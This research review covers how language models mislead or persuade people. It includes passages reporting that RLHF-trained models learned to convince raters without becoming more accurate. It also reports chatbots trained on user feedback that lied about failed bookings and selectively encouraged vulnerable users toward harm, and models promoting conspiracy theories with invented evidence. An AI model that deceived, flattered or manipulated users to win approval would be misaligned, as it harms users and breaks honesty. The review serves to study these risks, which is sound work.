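The share of outputs that were actually correct barely rose in any of the three settings. The raters used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs, so they had not become lazier. The arguments had become more consistent, and invented evidence, such as statistics, had become more relevant. The programs had become harder to read but better at passing the few simple tests that raters wrote. One program passed all of a rater's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones, while the untrained model's attempt passed 58.3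 per cent of the official tests.

A later check of the code weakened this result considerably. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found that the training software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model never saw the story. The model was therefore like the council chatbot that lacks the rules, and the reward model was like a rater who can't look them up.

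Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three settings with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the score no longer rose while accuracy fell.

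They did not repeat the part with human raters, so they could not tell whether a model had become more convincing without becoming less accurate. They also did not retrain the coding model, though they found that the software had cut short about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward models' limited information was part of the design, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

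The human results still show that a model can mislead people without being told to. They give little evidence of how often normal training has this effect. The correction suggests that the risk is greatest when neither the model nor the rater can find the right answer, and this could also happen with hard questions in real use.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar side effect from another RLHF experiment. After training, more than 80 per cent of the model's replies received the top rating. But in a test with a marketplace scenario, the replies also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, for example by mentioning only the one town where shops did well.

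### Learning which users to mislead

Companies can also train on feedback from users, such as a thumbs up. This feedback is free, and users reveal personal details in conversation that a model isn't usually given about paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small version of Llama 3 on simulated user feedback, with other language models playing the users and rating the replies.

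In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In a second setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or use violence, because those users rewarded encouragement. It also learned to agree with extreme political views, and to leave out the risks when users were unsure whether to do something harmful. Most of these behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had already been through safety training.

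The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice.

A chatbot can get more thumbs up by treating even a small group of users differently, but only if it can recognise them reliably. Suppose 98 of 100 users give a thumbs up only to sound advice, and two give one only to encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs up, and encouraging just those two gets 100. If the chatbot also encouraged three of the other 98 by mistake, the total would fall to 97. Recognising the targets was easy in the simulation, because their profiles hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot still learned to target them when the profiles did not describe them as gullible, but real users may give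 fainter clues.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behaviour, and they showed no difference when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

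The main objection is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues set up the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues also cited Wen and colleagues' results with human participants as support, but that support is weaker now that Chandna and colleagues have found faults in the training behind those results.

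There is some evidence from real products. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* recounts. Flattery aimed at only a few users would presumably have been harder to notice.

*RLHS* (2025) develops a possible remedy, which is to collect ratings after simulating what happens next. A traveller who has learned that there is no ticket won't reward the chatbot for saying there is one. But hindsight helps less if the conversation has changed what the user wants.

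### Which version of the user should judge?

Standard training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- the possible states of the world, s
- the person's possible cognitive states, θ, which include beliefs, emotions and preferences
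- the actions the AI can take, a
- a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state, which gives the score that the person would assign to an action in that state.

The same person can therefore score the same action differently at different times. An instruction to maximise the user's reward is incomplete unless it specifies which version of the user does the scoring.

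In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist from the next round on, and he returns to his natural state if it leaves him alone. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows.

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

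Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and there are three rounds. The total reward depends on who judges.

| Who judges each round | Formula | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that moment | Σ R_θt | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | Σ R_θ0 | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | Σ R_θH | 30 | 300 |

An AI that follows the first or third formula will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he didn't want this beforehand. Carroll and colleagues argue that RLHF for chatbots resembles the third formula, since people judge a reply after it has had a chance to influence them. Under that formula, the AI scores higher by influencing Bob even in a single round, because influenced Bob gives it 100 points, while natural Bob would have given it only 10 for leaving him alone.

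Letting the original Bob judge gives his starting views permanent authority. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when training began, the AI would try to keep him one, even if he later had doubts.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the most cautious permits only behaviour that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, the AI could then only leave him alone.

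Too much caution would also rule out some good influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when tired but wants them once she has exercised. Her reward scores are the same as Bob's, so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart, yet many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. Similarly, a student may resent a difficult course at first and value it afterwards.

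The numbers in these examples are invented, and philosophers dispute whether it makes sense to add up scores from different versions of a person. The examples show that an objective can reward changing the user, but not that any particular product has learned to do so.

### Becoming surer without learning more

Sycophancy usually strengthens a view the user already has. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how this could mislead even a perfectly rational person. A sycophantic AI picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, but the user assumes those examples are a fair sample of the world.

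Suppose someone is trying to guess a rule for sequences of three numbers. The true rule is "any increasing numbers", but she thinks "even numbers going up by two" is equally likely. Say one in ten of the increasing sequences she might see fits her rule. If she sees 4, 6, 8 and assumes it is a random example of the true rule, the odds in favour of her rule rise to 10 to 1. After another such sequence, they are 100 to 1, and she is about 99 per cent sure of the wrong rule.

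Every example was genuine. But an AI that always picks sequences to match her guess would have shown her the same ones whichever rule was true, so her confidence in her guess should still be 50 per cent. If the examples had been random, there would have been a 90 per cent chance that the first one ruled out her guess.

The paper also reports an experiment with a number-rule task. Random sequences that fitted the true rule showed people numbers they didn't expect. The sycophantic AI did not, which left people strongly committed to beliefs that had little evidence behind them. Steve Rathje and colleagues reported in a 2025 study, cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), that sycophantic AI makes people's attitudes more extreme and increases overconfidence.

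If researchers compare a sycophantic chatbot only with one that argues back, they can't tell whether agreement made people surer or disagreement made them less sure. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) therefore includes a neutral chatbot that presents several perspectives. As its title indicates, sycophancy may also affect how people feel about talking to other people.

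Developers can make a model more sycophantic while training it for something else. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared ordinary models with versions trained to be friendlier. To separate sycophancy from other errors, the researchers asked each question with and without a statement of the user's wrong belief, and measured how many more mistakes the models made when it was included.

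In longer conversations, the user and the chatbot may reinforce each other. *Technological folie à deux* simulated a user who suspected that colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch, and tracked how paranoid both sides' messages became. A language model played the user, so the simulation shows only that this mutual reinforcement is possible. *Characterizing the spiral* cites evidence that conversations tend to continue longer when chatbots endorse users' delusions. This may be because people with strong delusions talk for longer anyway. But if the endorsement does keep them talking, training a chatbot to prolong conversations would reward it for endorsing delusions.

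### Suggestions that finish the sentence

A writing assistant can influence people without addressing them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished texts.

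*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) found that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also significantly more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards. The paragraphs alone would have been weak evidence of a change in opinion, because people may accept a suggestion just to save typing.

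Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. That would be about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Many of the persuasive conversations described earlier had a similar effect, although the studies differ too much for a close comparison.

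Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their views. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on people defending words they agreed to include in their own writing, though the comparison is less reliable than the randomised one because people chose whether to accept suggestions. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reports that the same kind of content had a weaker effect when people read it as ordinary text. So although some suggestions may have contained a reason for the opinion, exposure to those reasons can't fully explain the shift.

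*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. When people write with inline suggestions, they spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more evaluating and developing the suggested ones. If Maya were writing to the council with an assistant that favoured the charge, she might never think of her mother's trips.

Most participants in the *Science Advances* experiments didn't notice the influence. The Transmitter reports that most described the biased suggestions as "reasonable and balanced". Warning people before or after they wrote made no significant difference; "nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American. The researchers had modelled the warnings on those in real AI products, according to a passage quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*. A more specific warning, such as one that names the side the assistant favours, might work better.

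Influence can also have effects its designers don't intend. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes a study of writing suggestions meant to counter stereotypes about women at work. The suggestions used words such as "confident" and "ambitious" to describe a female job candidate, but people who wrote with them became less likely to say they would enjoy working with her.

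In all these writing experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the assistant a slant. The results show that people can absorb a slant without noticing it, but not how slanted ordinary assistants are. The researchers also surveyed participants straight after the writing task. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion in chatbot conversations had little effect on political views, so influence in everyday use may be much weaker than in a single session devoted to one issue. But large numbers of people may use the same biased model, and a small shift in all of them could change a population's position on a policy, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

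## Do true claims persuade better than false ones?

Biased assistants would be less worrying if people resisted false claims more than true ones. They may, because AI seems to persuade people largely with evidence, and a true claim usually has more good evidence behind it than a false one. To measure this truth sensitivity, researchers need the same chatbot to argue for both truths and falsehoods, but the best-known early study tested only one.

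### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists had often attributed belief in conspiracy theories to emotional needs, such as the need to feel in control, and expected such beliefs to resist evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that believers had never seen good evidence against their specific reasons. They asked 2,190 American believers to describe a theory and what convinced them of it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into one sentence, which the believer rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The chatbot then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group chatted about a neutral topic.

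In the first of two studies, people who talked to the chatbot lost about a fifth of their initial belief in the theory, a fall 16.8 points larger than the control group's. Of those who talked to the chatbot, 27 per cent ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. In the second study, the difference between the groups was 12.3 points. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

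A professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 sampled claims true and one misleading, so most of these people probably ended up with more accurate beliefs. But the chatbot argued for the true position almost every time, so a credulous person would have improved just as much. In 1.2 per cent of cases, people had named a true theory, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control programme. Belief in these theories did not fall, but there were so few cases that the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

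In *Just the facts*, the same three researchers tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. The chatbot still reduced belief when people knew that it aimed to change their minds, when it kept its replies short, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the chatbot tried to persuade people without giving counter-evidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found in a separate experiment that the method also works on people who think they are talking to a human, so it doesn't depend on people trusting machines more than humans.

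Evidence is scarce just after a dramatic event, when many conspiracy theories start. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, the chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points more than a neutral chat, and by about 6 points more than a list of the known facts. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the chatbot relied less on facts than with older theories, and more on urging caution and asking questions. Urging caution is sensible, but it would also lower belief in a rumour that later turned out to be true.

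### The same chatbot on the other side

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran the missing comparison in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the experiments included only those who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. Choosing unsure people mattered because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. Participants were then randomly assigned to a chatbot that argued for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so a fall in belief was nearly always a move towards the truth.

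The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. In both, the prompt allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. In the third, the ordinary version had instructions to use only accurate claims.

| Chatbot | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) | False claims when arguing for (per cent) | False claims when arguing against (per cent) |
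|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5 | 11.8 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 4.0 |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot moved people about as far towards the theory as away from it, although it made far more false claims when promoting the theory. Truth sensitivity was −1.5 points in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second, and neither figure differs clearly from zero. The intervals allow an advantage for true claims of at most about 1 point in the first and 3.6 in the second. Despite the usual safeguards, the ordinary chatbot tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where it was told to.

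In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, but only 7 per cent did when it argued for it, a difference the averages don't show. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may be more likely to produce large changes of mind. Part of the difference may come from the scale, though. The average person started at 55, so more people had room to fall 40 points than to rise 40.

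People also preferred the chatbot that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the chatbot that argued against the theory. They also reported getting more new information from it (6.2 out of 10 compared with 5.1), even though it had told them more falsehoods, and their trust in AI rose more. The second experiment gave similar results. The likely reasons are that the chatbot agreed with an idea they already found partly credible, and that invented facts are bound to be new to the reader.

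### Undoing the damage

After the conversation, everyone who had talked with the misleading chatbot learned that it might have lied. They then had a second conversation, in which a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the first chatbot's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, one participant rated their belief in the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The rating was 49 at the start, 99 after the misleading conversation and 10 after the correction.

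These reversals are reassuring because they show that the new beliefs had not become fixed. They are weaker evidence that people weighed the arguments. Someone who agrees with whoever spoke last would also go from 49 to 99 to 10, and learning that a chatbot has lied to you is a reason to doubt its conclusion whatever the rebuttal contains. In the fourth experiment, people who had first talked with a chatbot that argued against the theory also had a second conversation and kept their lower ratings, but the second chatbot was not trying to revive the theory. Outside an experiment, people also can't count on receiving a correction.

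### Keeping the chatbot to accurate claims

The instruction to use only accurate claims cut the misleading effect by about two thirds and left the other side's effect roughly unchanged. The chatbot failed to promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the chatbot did promote the theory, it was only 64 per cent as effective as the ordinary version. Costello and colleagues put most weight on the conversations where the chatbot changed sides, but their figures suggest that the weaker arguments mattered at least as much. If the chatbot had always promoted the theory, but at 64 per cent effectiveness, the effect would have fallen from 11.9 points to about 7.6, which is more than half of the actual fall to 4.6.

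Among comparable conversations in which the chatbot kept to its side, arguing against the theory was about 3 points more effective than arguing for it. The interval runs from 0.1 to 6.1, so the advantage might be very small. The researchers also did not preregister a separate plan for this experiment, and they recruited its participants separately from the earlier ones.

Accurate claims could still mislead. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points, and the equivalent quarter in the third experiment raised it by 5. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. For example, a chatbot might describe a real government cover-up from decades ago, mention an unexplained detail of a recent event, and leave the reader to connect the two.

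The fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models at the time, again allowing them to invent evidence. When asked to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14, because it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of those conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 per cent. A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories on request, although the other three developers had not done so. Among the other three models, those that made a higher share of false claims were not more persuasive. About 41 per cent of Claude's claims were false, compared with 82 per cent of Grok's and 89 per cent of Gemini's, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

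### What people would post

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After the chatbot argued for the theory, the share who would post in support rose by at most 9 points with any model, and none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from chance.

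This is the strongest sign of a truth advantage in the four experiments. In conversations where the models did as instructed, arguing against the theory changed posts about three times as much as arguing for it. The gap also appeared among people whose own belief had not moved in the chatbot's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing something that may be false, partly because it could damage their reputation. If so, this caution gives some protection to the people around a misled person, though not to the misled person. But concern for reputation might also make someone hesitate to share a true claim that sounds like a conspiracy theory, so the caution isn't necessarily a judgment about what is true.

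### Right and wrong quiz answers

Conspiracy theories are an unusual kind of claim, but Liu and colleagues also tested persuasion on ordinary quiz questions. For each question, they randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Some people took the quiz without a persuader. A follow-up study replaced some of the questions and used a different model, DeepSeek v3. The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly.

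| Persuader | No persuader | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| Human | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up) | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 |

True claims did not persuade better than false ones by this measure. Claude raised people's accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for falsehood. Someone who met each kind of argument half the time would get about 69 per cent right, slightly less than by working alone.

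However, the quiz-takers got about 30 per cent of the questions wrong on their own, so they had much more room to get worse than to get better. Claude's truthful arguments removed 12.2 of those 30 points, or about 41 per cent of the errors. Its false arguments removed 15.1 of the other 70 points, or about 22 per cent of the correct answers. By this measure, the truthful arguments were nearly twice as effective. The change in percentage points is the better guide to whether users end up with accurate answers. The proportional change comes closer to measuring how people respond to good and bad arguments, but it still partly reflects what they already knew.

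Truth sensitivity also grew during the quiz, so people seem to have learned something about the chatbot, if not about the subject. With each question, they became 1.6 percentage points less likely to agree with Claude when it argued for a wrong answer, but their agreement showed no clear decline when it argued for a right one. After someone had stayed at least 80 per cent confident of a correct answer against Claude's arguments, their agreement with it was lower, at 60.5 per cent compared with 72.6.

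Jones and colleagues found that people can completely fail to learn how reliable a chatbot is. In two of their experiments, a chatbot discussed four questions with each participant and then argued against their answer to a fifth, which they were unsure of. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had been right four times persuaded 95 per cent of them on the fifth question, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 61 per cent. When they didn't see the correct answers, the figures were 90 and 89 per cent.

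Liu and colleagues' participants may have done better because they knew more. They got 70 per cent of their questions right without help, while those in Jones and colleagues' experiments got about half right. Someone who knows an answer can notice when a chatbot gets it wrong, and then distrust the chatbot on questions they can't check.

In Jones and colleagues' two experiments, the first conversations were about answers people were highly confident in, and the results fit this explanation. Chatbots changed 84 per cent of these answers when they argued for the truth and 57 per cent when they argued for a falsehood. Arguing for the truth had no clear advantage on the last question.

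Being confident of a correct answer only partly protects people from being talked out of it. In a third experiment, the chatbot argued against a correct answer that participants were, on average, 95 per cent sure of. When the chatbot had been wrong on all four earlier questions and participants had received no feedback, 48 per cent of them still gave up the correct answer.

### Voters and uneven accuracy

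A chatbot may be less accurate when arguing for one side in an election than for the other. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots support candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. According to a summary from Nature Asia (2025), the inaccuracies were uneven even when the chatbots were explicitly told to be truthful, and participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

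The table compares the two sides' accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. It also shows how many more people in every 100 said they would vote for a candidate after talking with that candidate's chatbot instead of the opponent's. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the chatbot.

| Election | Gap in accuracy (points) | Votes gained by the candidate with the more accurate chatbot | Votes gained by the other candidate |
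|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.5 | Harris, 3.1 | Trump, 2.2 |
| Canada | about 2 | Carney, 8.4 | Poilievre, 9.8 |
| Poland | 6.3 | Trzaskowski, 9.5 | Nawrocki, 6.3 |

In all three countries, the chatbot supporting the right-wing candidate was less accurate. In a fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, accuracy did not differ clearly between the sides. An AI model did the fact-checking, so its own political bias might have produced the differences in accuracy. To test this, Lin and colleagues compared its ratings of 207 news articles with those of professional fact-checkers and found a correlation of 0.79. They also showed 80 of its assessments to a panel of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who on average agreed with every one. However, the panel could see the AI's verdicts and may have partly deferred to them.

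The less accurate chatbots were not clearly less persuasive. The confidence intervals for the two sides overlap in each country, even in the United States, where the gap in accuracy was widest. But this is only weak evidence about whether true claims persuade better, because a preference for a candidate is neither true nor false, and the two sides differed in their arguments as well as their accuracy. In a News & Views article quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai conclude more narrowly that AI persuasion "can exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". An instruction to be truthful can't correct a falsehood that the model treats as true.

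### Does evidence have to favour the truth?

The argument that true claims persuade better is that people respond to evidence, and there is more and better evidence for true claims, so true claims should win once AI makes arguments easy to produce. *Just the facts* supports the premise that people respond to evidence. The argument is weak on the quality and amount of evidence, because a chatbot's user usually sees only what the chatbot presents as evidence.

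Suppose Maya thinks road charges are equally likely to cut traffic or make no difference. If they work, any town that introduces one has an 80 per cent chance of recording a fall in traffic. If they don't, the chance is 20 per cent. An honest chatbot reports the result from a randomly chosen town with a charge, where traffic fell. That result is four times as likely if charges work, so Maya's belief should rise from 50 to 80 per cent. If a chatbot would have invented the fall regardless, its report is not evidence, and she should stay at 50. But the two messages look the same. If she trusts both, her belief rises to 80 per cent whether or not charges work, and her truth sensitivity is zero.

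Now suppose the chatbot must be accurate but can choose which of five towns to cite. If charges work, at least one town will almost certainly have recorded a fall. If they don't, the chance is still 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Hearing about a town with a fall should therefore raise Maya's belief only to about 60 per cent, although it may rise to 80 per cent if she doesn't know how the chatbot chose the town. The accuracy rule still gives truth some advantage, because a chatbot arguing for a useless charge would find no town to cite about a third of the time. In the third conspiracy experiment, the accuracy rule also weakened the case for false theories without removing it.

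Evidence-based persuasion therefore favours truth only if something ties the chatbot's evidence to the facts. That could be a limit on what the chatbot may claim, the listener's own knowledge, or quick feedback about who was right. In the experiments, true claims persuaded people little or no better than false ones when none of these was present.

General distrust of AI is a poor defence against false claims, because it makes true ones less persuasive too. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A short message describing the model as biased against the participant's party made the corrections 28 per cent less effective. In the four conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade both towards false theories and away from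 them.

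## Do users gain knowledge and skill they can use without the AI?

A chatbot can give people only accurate information and still leave them unable to use it after the conversation ends. Most persuasion experiments can't detect this because they don't include a task that people do alone. In studies that test people afterwards, participants usually learn facts from chatbots about as well as from a web search. Skill is harder to gain, and seems to depend on how much of the thinking the chatbot leaves to the user.

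### Chatbots compared with web search

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) estimated from a survey that 13 per cent of eligible British voters used a chatbot to find information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. They then ran randomised trials with 2,858 other people. Participants rated how far they agreed with 16 statements on each of four issues: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Half the statements were true (for example, that the UK's ten warmest years on record have all come since 2002) and half were false (for example, that the prison population has tripled in ten years). Participants then researched two of the issues, some with a chatbot and some with a search engine, and rated the statements again.

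Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, by about the same amount with chatbots as with search. The chatbot users finished sooner. According to the AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, beliefs improved most on the issues people had researched. Seeing the statements twice would alone have had the same effect on all four issues, so the research itself helped.

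The answer key had flaws. It marked as true a statement that renewables already provide half of the UK's energy, but they provide about half of its electricity and a much smaller share of its total energy. Anyone who learned the difference would have lost marks. The second ratings also came straight after the research, so they don't show what people remembered later.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety with nationally representative American samples. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no outside help, and about as much as people who used Google. The ChatGPT users also understood the material they had looked up better than the Google users did.

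Other research favours web search. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* describes seven experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which those who searched the web gained deeper knowledge than those who used a chatbot, and cared more about what they had learned. The two sets of results are compatible, because someone can recognise a true statement after reading a one-line summary but may need to read and compare several sources before they can explain the subject.

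### Why a persuasive chatbot still informed people

In separate trials, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to persuade people or to flatter them. People's knowledge rose as much as it did with an ordinary prompt. This finding seems to conflict with the British persuasion experiments, where the most persuasive chatbots were often the least accurate.

One likely reason is that the persuasive prompt allowed only logical arguments and true information. A similar instruction removed about two thirds of the misleading effect in the conspiracy experiments. Participants also had a research task, so they chose what to ask, whereas in most persuasion experiments the chatbot steers the conversation towards the view it is arguing for.

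The measure may also have hidden some of the persuasion, because software randomly chose which side the chatbot argued. Suppose the trial had covered the road charge in Maya's town, and the chatbot never lied but raised only points that helped its side. It would teach people true claims that supported its side and correct false claims that went against it. The table shows how far belief in each kind of claim might move, in points out of 100.

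| Kind of claim | Chatbot argues for the charge | Chatbot argues against the charge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, favours the charge | +20 | 0 | +10 |
| True, counts against the charge | 0 | +20 | +10 |
| False, favours the charge | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| False, counts against the charge | −20 | 0 | −10 |

On average, belief in true claims rises by 10 points and belief in false ones falls by 10, whichever side the chatbot takes. A balanced chatbot that moved every belief 10 points in the right direction would get the same score. But a person who talked with a chatbot arguing for the charge would have learned only facts that favour the charge, and would probably support it more.

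Luettgau and colleagues report no analysis by side, and the statistical models they describe have no term for it, so their results can't rule out this kind of one-sided learning. The results are, however, evidence against widespread deception. If the chatbot had pushed every claim in its side's favour, true or false, the changes would have cancelled out and knowledge would have risen much less than with the ordinary prompt.

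The flattering chatbot raises the same problem. It supported whatever each person already believed, so people on opposite sides may have learned different facts but got similar scores.

### Explanations that raise confidence

Knowledge and confidence don't always rise together. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) studied 397 conversations about political issues between a chatbot and 152 people in the United States and India. They gave the chatbot news articles and instructed it to act as a tutor, helping people weigh the evidence without giving them final answers. Before and after each conversation, people answered questions about the issue and rated how confident they were that they understood it.

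When explanations made up more of the chatbot's replies, people's confidence rose more, but their knowledge gains were no larger and, if anything, slightly smaller. Furniturewala and colleagues argue that explanations improve knowledge by getting people to think harder, which they measured by counting words in people's messages that suggest reasoning or uncertainty. However, their estimate of the effect through this route is negative, meaning more explanation went with smaller gains. This may be because people think less when the chatbot does most of the explaining. The chatbot wrote about seven times as many words as users did.

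Longer conversations were associated with larger knowledge gains among people who wrote reflectively and among those who felt able to understand politics. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the explanations or conversation lengths, so these associations may only reflect differences between the people.

### A month of discussing fake news with an AI

Learning a fact about the prison population does little to help people judge a rumour about something else. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested whether a persuasive AI also teaches people to spot fake news for themselves. They used captioned news pictures, some real and some made by AI.

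Sixty-seven people took part in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session they judged two real and two fake items, discussed them with GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged four new items alone. GPT-4o could search the web. Its instructions were to persuade people of the correct answer, and were adapted from Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy beliefs.

After the conversations, people's accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher than before. Those who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81 per cent of conversations, and those who started with the right answer nearly always kept it. But on new items, which they judged alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They recognised real items about as well as before, but got worse at identifying fakes. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may eventually weaken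 people's ability to detect misinformation.

The experiment can't establish this, because it had no group that judged the same items over the same month without an AI. The unaided test came at the end of a 40-minute session, and by the third session people may have been bored or tired. Rani and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible cause and recommend adding a group that works without an AI.

The 15.3-point decline also lacks a baseline from before AI use, because people had already talked with the AI when they took the first unaided test. The judgements people made at the start of each session are a better guide to lasting skill. These were 6.8 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, with an interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. In the second session, they were slightly more accurate than in the first.

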